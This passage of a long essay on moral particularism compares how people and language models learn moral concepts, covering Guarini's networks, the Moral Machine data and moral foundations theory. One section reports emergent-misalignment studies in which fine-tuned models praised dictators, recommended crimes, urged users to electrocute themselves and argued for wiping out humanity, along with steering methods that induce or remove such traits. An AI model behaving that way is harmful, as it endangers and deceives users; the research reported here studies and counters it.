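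McDowell's answer to the fourth step comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that this is the same procedure. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits both our rule and the pupil's. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, so a pattern in the examples can't by itself explain how people continue. People continue in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as the same. This resembles Wentworth's argument about babies and apples, that one or two examples are enough only for a learner with strong expectations.

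But if this defeats the pattern argument, it does so for every concept, including "add 2", which has a formula. The encyclopedia's entry on the debate points out that particularism would then hold wherever people apply concepts, and so would reveal nothing distinctive about morality. Moral words could still follow a pattern, since the example shows only that learners need more than the cases they are shown to find one.

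Another answer disputes the fifth step. A follower of McDowell can say that cruel acts do resemble one another, but only in being cruel, and that people who share a moral outlook can recognize this resemblance directly while outsiders can't. It is difficult to explain how anyone recognizes it. A child's verdict that an act was cruel depends on information such as hearing a shout, seeing a face crumple and knowing who broke the toy. If the child's verdicts vary reliably with that information, the two are related, even if only someone with a moral outlook can easily follow the relation.

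A better version of the answer, open to a follower of McDowell, is that a child has more to go on than the outsider because the child also feels something on seeing the face crumple. Such feelings may track similarities between cases that are extremely hard to describe in terms of injuries and broken toys. The pattern would then exist in the non-moral facts about the act and the people who react to it, but a learner without those reactions would find it much harder to detect.

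### Whether a particularist can learn right from wrong

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's charge, in its general form, is that we get moral concepts from experience of instances, and that the instances must be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, published before their essay appeared in print, Dancy (1999) argues that this inference is unsound.

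Dancy's encyclopedia entry describes what he thinks people learn instead. Competent speakers know many uses of "and". It joins two facts in "it rained and it snowed", but works differently in "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?" Dancy denies that these uses share a core meaning. Speakers learn a range of contributions the word can make, which lets them understand new ones. In the same way, someone with moral experience knows a range of differences that cruelty can make. Past cases show them what to look for in a new case but don't settle that case.

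This is a plausible description of an experienced judge, but it largely fails to answer the pattern argument. It doesn't explain how knowing a concept's old uses makes a new use intelligible, because "a range of contributions" only names that ability. Nate Jackson, in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, makes the related complaint that Dancy describes moral competence but says too little about moral education.

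Dancy did suggest a mechanism. Artificial neural networks learn categories without being given rules for them, so they might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Paul Churchland, a philosopher who has long used neural networks as a model of the mind, defends a similar view in *Rules*. He compares moral knowledge to the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master, and argues that no living creature could find the relevant rules among a vast number and apply them in time to act.

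Networks are good evidence that a learner can manage without stated rules, but poor evidence that moral concepts are shapeless. A network does well on new cases only if they resemble its training cases in some way that is detectable from its inputs. A learner that stores randomly labelled cases, like the odour mixtures in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations, has no basis for judging a new one. A particularist who points to networks that succeed on new moral cases has therefore accepted that a pattern exists, and is defending only the claim that nobody can write it down.

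### Jack, Jill and the permissible killings

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by training a small network to classify descriptions of actions as permissible or impermissible (Guarini 2006, *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*). According to Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Guarini trained the network on 22 cases and tested it on 38 others. One training case, in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, was labeled permissible, while another, in which Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, was labeled impermissible.

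The network did fairly well on the new cases, but it was sensitive to the choice of training cases. Unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases, the network could treat men and women differently, because with so few examples it couldn't distinguish an accidental link between a name and a verdict from a moral principle.

Guarini found reclassification harder than classification. People often change their minds about one case by comparing it with another. If they judge the two differently but can't find a relevant difference, they may revise one of the verdicts. The network couldn't do this or give reasons for its verdicts. Guarini thinks moral reasoning needs both abilities, which suggests that principles may be useful for correcting judgements even if people don't need them to make judgements.

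In later work Guarini trained a larger version of the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. It processed each case one phrase at a time, covering who acted, whether they killed or let someone die, the motive, and the consequence. The network had 24 internal units, so it represented each case as a point in 24 dimensions. The direction in which these points varied most separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones, though the training had not specified which cases were alike.

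Some of the cases resembled Judith Jarvis Thomson's example in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself in the next nine months. Guarini's training labels allowed a person to let someone die to escape a burden imposed by force, but not to kill for the same purpose. The network classified the killing as impermissible, but the killing was closer to the permissible cases by a measure of distance that accounts for how widely each group of cases is spread. An analogy may be able to persuade someone to change a verdict because two cases can have opposite labels and still be close in most other respects.

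Guarini concludes that principles of Ross's general type describe the network better than Dancy's holism does. Each feature always pushes the verdict in the same direction, but how strongly it pushes depends on the context. Dancy had offered this kind of learner as an alternative to principles, but in this case it behaved as though it had principles.

We can't tell from this result what human morality is like, because Guarini chose the cases and labels and may have followed a fairly simple principle in doing so. The network's size is another reason for caution. If its units were connected in the standard way, it had 8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24 = 792 adjustable weights, more than twice the 326 cases it sorted, so although its success on new cases is evidence of a pattern, the network itself is not a short rule.

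### Counting what a learner has to find

A "pattern" can be a short rule or a very long one, and counting the numbers needed to write each rule down makes the dispute clearer. Suppose we describe every act by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it breaks a promise or causes pain. These features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations.

The simplest rule is linear. It compares a weighted sum of the 20 features with a threshold, so it has 21 parameters. Each feature counts in the same direction and by the same amount in every case.

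Holism requires more. Let F be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, and let G be 1 at a funeral and 0 elsewhere. We want humour to count for the remark in most places and against it at a funeral. The formula

score = F − 3 × F × G

gives a funny remark a score of 1 in most places and −2 at a funeral. No pair of separate weights can do this, because the humour would add the same amount in both places. The term F × G does the job of the extra cell in the exclusive-or problem. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of features, so a rule with a weight for every pair needs 21 + 190 = 211 numbers.

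| Rule | Numbers needed for 20 features | For 40 features | Position it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight for each feature | 21 | 41 | Ross's duties, if each had a fixed weight (Ross did not supply any) |
| Also a weight for each pair | 211 | 821 | Holism in which one fact can defeat, reverse or intensify another |
| Also a weight for each group of three | 1,351 | 10,701 | Holism in which a third fact can change how one affects another |
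| A separate verdict for every combination | 1,048,576 | About 1.1 trillion | Supervenience without any further pattern |

Guarini's reading of his network falls between the top two rows, because a feature's strength varies but its direction doesn't. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, two generalists, accept holism but argue that practical wisdom requires a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways. They could accept any of the first three rows. The bottom row is the kind of list that supervenience guarantees, which both sides agree would not count as a moral principle because it is enormous, contains a lot of irrelevant detail and explains nothing.

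Some particularists hold a view that fits none of the rows. Richard Holton has proposed that a principle explains every moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. With 20 features this is impossible, because the full table is a finite set of principles. Holton's proposal makes sense only if the number of relevant features is unlimited. Selim Berker attributes a similar view to particularists generally, that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict. He objects that this makes it hard to say what it means for a single reason to "count in favour" of an act.

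Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that what people learn can't be a table of independent entries. A child who received ten moral lessons a day for ten years would get about 36,500 in all. Even if no two lessons were alike, they would cover only 3.5% of the table for 20 features. If every entry were independent, the child would have to guess at the other 96.5%, but people do far better than guessing, at least by one another's standards.

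However, their argument eliminates only the bottom row. A rule with 50,000 parameters would also be a pattern, since it is about 21 times shorter than the table. Nobody could state it in conversation or teach it as a list of principles, and 36,500 lessons would probably be too few to learn it without innate reactions or other knowledge to build on. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses the term "surveyable standard" for a principle of limited length and complexity. A rule with 21 numbers might just meet that definition, but one with 1,351 would not. McDowell could therefore be right that no code captures a moral outlook, even if his critics are right that it follows a pattern.

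A wrong rule can also look right when there are few examples. Cover's result shows that a readout with N adjustable numbers can fit nearly any set of labels on well under 2N cases. A philosopher who tests a theory with 21 free weights on 30 examples will probably find weights that fit, whether or not the theory is true. For the rule with pairs, even fitting 300 examples would prove little. Only success on cases that weren't used to choose the weights would count as evidence, and moral philosophers rarely discuss hundreds of cases at once.

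A rule that is short in words can be long in this table. The rule "an act is wrong if an odd number of the 20 features are present" takes one sentence to state, but changing any single feature reverses the verdict, so a learner who judged each new case by its nearest neighbours would always be wrong. A rule's length also depends on the choice of features. If right acts were those that produce the most pleasure, a learner that could measure pleasure would need only that one quantity, while a learner that had to work out the pleasure from bodily movements and sounds would need a far longer rule to sort the same acts.

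### Why a missing value could matter

AI alignment researchers have a similar dispute, about how long a description of human values must be. In essays from 2007 and 2009, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are complex and fragile. They are complex in that no short description captures what people want. In one of his examples, a machine grants wishes by choosing among possible futures, and its owner asks it to get his mother as far as possible from a burning building. The machine picks a future in which the building explodes and throws her out. The owner also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things he didn't think to mention.

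Yudkowsky calls values fragile if leaving out a single one can ruin the result. He imagines a powerful system that has every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever, a future most people would find nearly worthless.

Whether an omission does this much harm depends on how the values combine. Suppose a system divides 100 units of effort between pleasure and variety but counts only pleasure, so it puts all 100 units into pleasure. If the true value is the sum of the two, nothing is lost, since any division gives 100. If the true value is their product, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the system's choice gives 100 × 0 = 0. The argument for fragility therefore relies on interactions of the kind that holists describe, or at least on each good thing becoming less valuable as we get more of it. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan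 Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete measure of what people want will eventually leave them worse off than when it started.

One reply is that complexity doesn't prevent learning, as the network behind the principal odour map shows for smells. Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, argued this in 2022 using the example of human faces. A written description of a face would be long and probably incomplete, but networks that learn from photographs produce faces with all their parts in place. The analogy is imperfect because such a network produces typical faces, whereas a system that pursues a goal looks for extreme cases. When researchers search for the image that a classifier scores highest for a category, they often get one that no person would put in that category.

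Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had already weakened the case for pessimism, because they could judge everyday outcomes much as people do. Yudkowsky answered that he had never doubted that a capable AI system could learn what people value. He thinks the difficulty is making the system act on that knowledge. If he is right, the complexity of values matters mainly for whoever has to specify or train the goal. A goal that takes 50,000 numbers to specify leaves more room for error than one that takes 21, even if the system can predict human verdicts well.

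### The things people value and the values themselves

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind converge on the same concepts, offers a more hopeful possibility. If it is right, an AI system might form a concept of human values without anyone specifying it, and its designers would only have to find that concept and point to it. In an online discussion of the hypothesis, Wentworth distinguished human values from their inputs, the things in the world that people care about. He raised his estimate of the chance that the hypothesis holds and the inputs are natural abstractions from about 70% to at least 85%, but he was less certain whether the values themselves are a natural abstraction.

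In the parameter count, the inputs are the features and the values are the weights. Convergence on natural abstractions could give an AI system the same 20 features that people use, such as persons, promises, pain and freedom, but the system would still lack the 21 or 211 weights that turn those features into verdicts. Two people can mean the same thing by "freedom" and disagree about how much safety to give up for it. Their disagreement is some evidence that they share the concept, because otherwise they would be talking about different things.

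Sharing the features would still help a lot, because a learner that already had the concept of a promise would need a far shorter rule than one that had to work from pixels or the positions of atoms. But if moral concepts are shapeless, the gain is limited, because the rule from non-moral features to "cruel" might still be very long. The shared features would also have to include concepts such as cruelty and fairness, the same concepts whose naturalness is in doubt.

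Values have effects far from the people who hold them. They influence what people buy, write, vote for and punish, so representing them should help a system predict human behaviour. Values could be described as a property of the abstract object "human", much as a way of branching is a property of the object "tree". A good predictor would then learn about them along with everything else about people. A learner that has no moral reactions could also predict how people would react and use that prediction as another feature. However, competent speakers can be wrong about which acts are cruel, as Väyrynen notes, and a system that predicts what people would call cruel will repeat their mistakes.

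Wentworth considers cultural differences the main kind of argument against treating human values as a natural abstraction. Minds can converge on a shared summary of human values only if one exists, and people in different societies may combine the same features with different weights. Each society's values could still have a compact summary. An anthropologist can learn an unfamiliar code of honour well enough to predict who will take offence at what, without adopting the code.

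## Moral judgement measured in people and in language models

Psychologists have collected millions of moral judgements from people, enough to estimate how long a rule must be to reproduce them. Language models provide another kind of evidence, because researchers can search their internal representations for whatever distinguishes good conduct from bad.

### Forty million decisions about a runaway car

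The Moral Machine is a website that presents dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor chooses which. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A program generated the dilemmas by varying nine factors. Six concern who is in each group: humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, men or women, young or old, fit or less fit, and of high or low social status. The other three are the number of lives, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

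For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the remaining factors. For age the difference was 49 percentage points. Since one group always dies, this means visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. They also strongly preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer, but only weakly preferred to save women over men and pedestrians over passengers.

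Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about themselves, and none of the nine preferences reversed with age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. Countries differed more, and formed three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the Southern cluster, which is largely Latin American. Visitors in different places therefore responded to the same features but weighted them differently.

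### What a simple model missed

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for the rule behind these choices. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their basic model gives each of 20 kinds of character a value and adds up the values in each group. It subtracts one penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve, and another if the group is crossing illegally. The higher a group's total v, the more likely a visitor is to save it:

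P(save left group) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right)).

This model has 22 parameters and correctly predicted 75.6% of choices not used to fit it. A neural network with more than 3,000 parameters, which could combine the same facts in any way, reached 76.8%, so the basic model missed some predictable variation in the choices.

Agrawal and colleagues could not find what the basic model was missing by listing the dilemmas where it was furthest from the data, because with so many dilemmas, the largest errors are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 visitors chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11.3% to 25.5% chose to kill the people. The network had learned from all the similar dilemmas and predicted 16.8% for this one. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for dilemmas where the basic model disagreed with the network instead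 of with the data.

The largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. Most visitors swerved to save the person, but the basic model often predicted that they wouldn't, because its penalties for swerving and crossing illegally can outweigh the person's higher value. In an invented example, a person is worth 1.0 and a dog 0.2, with penalties of 0.4 for swerving and 0.6 for crossing illegally. The person's total is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0, which is less than the dog's 0.2, so the model predicts that 45% of visitors will save the person. A rule that adds 1.2 to the human side whenever the choice is between humans and animals raises the prediction to 73%.

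The researchers added such rules in four rounds, until the model's accuracy matched the network's.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Both (the basic model) | 75.6% |
| Adding six contrasts, such as humans against animals and old against young | 76.0% |
| Adding finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
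| Adding combinations of two conditions | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

New experiments supported three of the subtler effects. Participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. They tended to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was crossing with them. When there was no crossing signal, they gave a woman or an athlete in the car's path the benefit of the doubt, but treated a man or a large person almost as if they were crossing illegally.

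The last row of the table is a ceiling on accuracy, because people disagree and no rule can predict both sides of a disagreement. It is slightly too high, since the researchers took the majorities from the same decisions they used for scoring. The ceiling is about 30.4 percentage points above the 50% that guessing would get right, and the basic model gains 25.6 of those points, or 84%. Adding interactions gains only 1.2 more. Facts change one another's weight in these dilemmas, as holists about reasons claim, but a model with a separate weight for each feature predicts nearly as well as one that includes interactions.

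The rule is short partly because of the features used to express it. The network received each dilemma as 42 numbers, most of them counts of each kind of character. "Humans against animals" would be an interaction among at least twenty of those counts, but it is a single term in the final model because the researchers already had the concepts "human" and "animal".

### What the dilemmas leave out

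The Moral Machine shows visitors everything relevant in one picture, which 42 numbers describe completely. Other moral decisions don't come with a list of features. In McDowell's example, kindness depends on noticing that somebody has a right at all, whereas the website's visitors are shown what is relevant. The website also leaves out promises, friendships, past wrongs and doubt about what will happen.

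The options people are given also affect their answers. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that a car should treat both groups equally, and most chose this over favouring people by age, sex or status. The original website did not offer that option. Its users' strong preference for the young also conflicts with guidelines from a German government commission, which Awad and colleagues discuss. The guidelines prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Forcing people to choose between two groups can therefore produce a clear pattern that they would reject as a principle.

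The data are good evidence that a fairly short rule predicts people's average verdicts once someone has listed the relevant features. Particularists and their critics mainly disagree about whether anyone could list the features that matter in ordinary life, and the data are weak evidence on that question.

### A few moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues have developed since 2004, a few dimensions underlie moral concern everywhere. The best-known version has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Researchers use questionnaires to ask people how much their moral judgements depend on, for example, whether someone suffered or showed disrespect. They then use factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If five foundations exist, the questions should form five groups.

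Tests of the five groups in different countries have given mixed results. In 2019 Burak Doğruyol and colleagues found that the groups fitted answers from 30 societies acceptably, but in 2020 Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier could not reproduce them in 27 countries. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the questionnaire using data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality and proportionality (giving people what they deserve), which makes six foundations. Oliver Scott Curry's rival theory has seven elements, each a form of cooperation such as helping relatives or returning favours. In ethnographic records from 60 societies, Curry and colleagues found that people almost always regarded these forms of cooperation as good.

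The number of dimensions depends on which questions researchers ask, as it did for odour descriptions. Factor analysis of a questionnaire counts the main ways in which people's answers differ, so even a stable number would not show that moral verdicts follow a short rule. Two people can care equally about loyalty and harm and still disagree about whether an employee should report a friend's fraud.

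The foundations are also moral concepts. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses them to turn 251,334 human judgements of everyday situations into lists of ten numbers, one each for care, harm, fairness, cheating and so on. Wanting to hear a recording of someone dying, for instance, scores only on degradation. Somebody had to recognise the degradation before it could be scored. Ten such numbers may summarise a moral description well, but the shapelessness thesis is about how people get from non-moral facts to that description.

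### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Language models learn moral words from ordinary text, without a list of features. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* finds that the models reproduce human moral categories only weakly. But researchers discovered by accident that the models link very different kinds of bad conduct.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset paired 6,000 ordinary requests for computer code with answers that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators, recommended crimes, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent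 misalignment.

The controls suggest that the broad misconduct depends on whether the training answers imply that their writer is willing to harm the user, rather than on the insecure code alone. Models trained on secure code did not show this misconduct. In another control, the user asked for insecure code for a security course and received much the same flawed answers. Models trained on these examples showed little of the misconduct.

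To measure misconduct, Betley and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites their rates for GPT-4o as 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 chosen in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also gives rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

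Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became misaligned, so losing that training does not fully explain the effect. When the researchers mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared with 25% bad answers for health and 75% for code.

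Fine-tuning on only 120 examples of secure code also reversed the change, reducing the share of misaligned answers to about 0.1%. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Emergent Mirage* that such rapid recoveries can be misleading. In their experiments with financial advice, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent recovery disappeared once the team made the lengths similar.

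The effect also varies widely between models. In Nadaf's tests of a model with 14 billion parameters, training on insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while the same code in an educational setting produced 4.5% to 8.0%, so the original control did not work in that model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured the increase in bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The two newest models changed least, though the one at 0.001 has an unusual design that may have limited what the fine-tuning could alter.

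### How to find a direction and test it

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called its activations. In Qwen2.5-14B the list has 5,120 numbers, so each state of the model is a point in 5,120 dimensions. To find a direction for misalignment, researchers collect examples of misaligned and aligned responses, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

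v = average for misaligned responses − average for aligned responses.

With two numbers instead of 5,120, suppose the averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A difference in averages could just accompany misconduct, so researchers change the activations to find out whether it contributes to it:

- *Adding.* They add a multiple of the direction to a normal model's activations while it writes, and check whether its answers become misaligned.
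- *Removing.* They subtract whatever part of the activations lies along the direction. For the activations (4, 7), that part has length 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the direction.

Doing the same with a random direction shows whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used this method in 2025 on models that had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the similarities were mostly above 0.8. Wang and colleagues report that adding the direction made an aligned model misaligned, and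 that removing one model's direction from many others made them more aligned. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned the same original model each time, so their result doesn't show that models fine-tuned from different originals share a direction.

Researchers at Anthropic developed a way to find such directions, which they call persona vectors, without first producing a misaligned model. The method starts from a description of a trait, such as being evil. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and again under instructions to avoid it, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait or track it to notice when the trait gets stronger.

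Without choosing the trait in advance, Wang and colleagues looked for directions using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 directions whose activity had grown most after training on bad answers, then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o. Ten of them had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

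The most effective direction responded to passages in which morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Adding it to GPT-4o produced answers like those of a comically evil character. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. This activity had already increased when 5% of the training answers were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

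Nadaf looked for a similar structure in a model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was careful, so any difference in activations came from the instruction. The differences for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. Removing the shared part throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of directions of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared part to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training data, not just from extending it to other topics.

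### A concept of good conduct or a contrast between characters

These experiments can be read as showing that language models have a compact concept of good conduct. Insecure code, dangerous medical advice and praise for dictators have little in common that can be described without moral words, yet training a model on one made it more likely to produce others, so it has found some pattern that connects them. But unlike the outsider who has to learn "cruel" from non-moral facts alone, the model was trained on text full of people calling things cruel, reckless and wrong.

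The other reading is that models have a coarse contrast between good and bad characters. Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind, in which a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, while learning to predict text. When it then trains on insecure code, becoming more like a villain makes the flawed answers easier to predict. The model also takes on the villain's other habits because it learned them together.

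Several findings favour the second reading. Many of the ten strongest directions that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm and satire, which are ways of speaking more than moral faults. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with such directions and found recurring stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Adding a single direction could misalign up to 62% of an aligned model's answers.

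The method also tends to produce a coarse contrast. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, however complicated the difference between the groups. The average difference between photographs taken in January and in July would separate snow from sunshine, but it wouldn't help much to date a photograph from April. The direction may also include differences unrelated to morality. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives this warning about its own direction, which was calculated from 50 pairs of responses.

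Even the contrast between good and bad characters may consist of several different contrasts. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. When they rewrote the medical advice as computer code, the similarity with the original version was only 0.46. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.28%.

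Drake and Eberstadt also obtained opposite effects from two interventions. Removing a model's own direction from its activations reduced its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when they pushed a model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, its misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

Models with the same overall score can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of these behaviours. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that inside GPT-4o, the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a direction for satire increased factual errors.

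In Li and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model was more likely to give a harmful answer when the original model represented the question as similar to the training data (the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73). Models only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern, so fine-tuned models do not simply switch to an evil character.

On balance, a few coarse, overlapping contrasts explain the experimental results better than a compact concept of good conduct does. Such contrasts can separate a helpful adviser from a villain, but they would not settle whether a nurse should break a promise to a dying patient to protect the patient's family, since a decent person might do either. Researchers could test this by taking dilemmas with two defensible options and checking whether each option's position along a misalignment direction predicts people's verdicts. If it does not,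 the model may still be capable of moral judgement, because that ability could depend on other parts of its activations.

### Verdicts under rewording

Tests of a model's answers show how well it handles such cases, regardless of what its internal directions mean. A model with a stable grasp of a moral distinction should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) analysed 129,156 judgements by four models about personal conflicts. Superficial rewording changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since the models also gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when they received identical text again.

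Retelling a conflict from another person's point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Some of these changes may not be errors, because the choice of narrator can affect what a reader reasonably infers about the people involved. But a judge who sides with whoever tells the story is easy to manipulate. Most of the instability occurred in ambiguous cases, where a coarse contrast between good and bad would also help least.

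The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer model families each gave the same verdict on both wordings of a dilemma in at least nine of ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rate could differ by about 20 percentage points. The study also changed the demographic details of the people in ten scenarios. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of scenarios with inconsistent verdicts from 30% to 10% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from 20% to 10% for GPT-5.5.

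A model can also be consistent because it misses a change that matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test with 30 moral scenarios in which small wording changes greatly altered the meaning. In one, a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which becomes "to shave him". In another, someone always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average moral rating of 2.56, but when "things for themselves" became "food for their children", the average fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the two versions 3.7 and 3.81.

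*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a model that argued about dilemmas from classic novels and received rewards for the arguments it rated best itself. Its answers became more consistent across different orderings of the options. The researchers concluded that training can produce this kind of consistency without improving the model's moral judgements.

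### The same verdict for different reasons

Comparing a model's verdicts with people's is a more direct test. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models' verdicts match the human majority's with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so with two equally common verdicts, 0.85 would mean agreement in 92.5% of cases. The people in the study agreed with one another about 88% of the time. But people and models differed in the moral grounds they selected for their verdicts.

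*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the considerations that people and models raised about 500 dilemmas. It looks closely at the 100 dilemmas with the most points that only people raised. In these, the points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm and benefit, while the points that only models raised were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. The researchers deliberately chose these cases to favour the human side, so the difference may be smaller in other cases.

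Differences in the reasons behind a judgement matter when a new case separates considerations that usually go together. Suppose that 95 of every 100 harmful acts in a test also break a rule, and none of the harmless acts do. A model that attends only to rules will correctly judge 95% of the harmful acts and all of the harmless ones. But it will approve every harmful act that breaks no rule, a failure that cannot be detected from the high score alone.

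### Disagreement between cultures

Language models tend to understate how much people disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies that gave models Moral Machine dilemmas. Larger models shared the average human preferences but exaggerated them, making almost the same choice every time on questions that divided people. If 70% of people would save the younger group, a model that always saves it matches the majority but leaves out the other 30%. The models' choices also depended on the language of the prompt, and matched human choices much better for speakers of some languages than for others.

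Surveys show a similar gap between models and people. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compares models' moral ratings of behaviour in different countries with people's answers to the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys. The models' ratings varied less between countries than people's answers did, especially on sexuality and the family, where people disagree most. The models also rated most behaviour as more acceptable than people did.

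Larger models and those trained to follow instructions often matched survey answers better. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), ratings from GPT-4o and some other models correlated relatively well with survey answers, while ratings from some others correlated negatively. Size alone did not guarantee a good match, and models that matched opinion in Western countries could be far off for communities with little text in their training data. Models released since these studies may do better.

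A model that has learned only the average weights can appear to have learned morality as a whole, because in most places it will usually agree with the majority. It will make most of its errors in communities whose weights differ from the average, and these are often the communities it has the least text about.

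## Whether separate learners arrive at the same concepts

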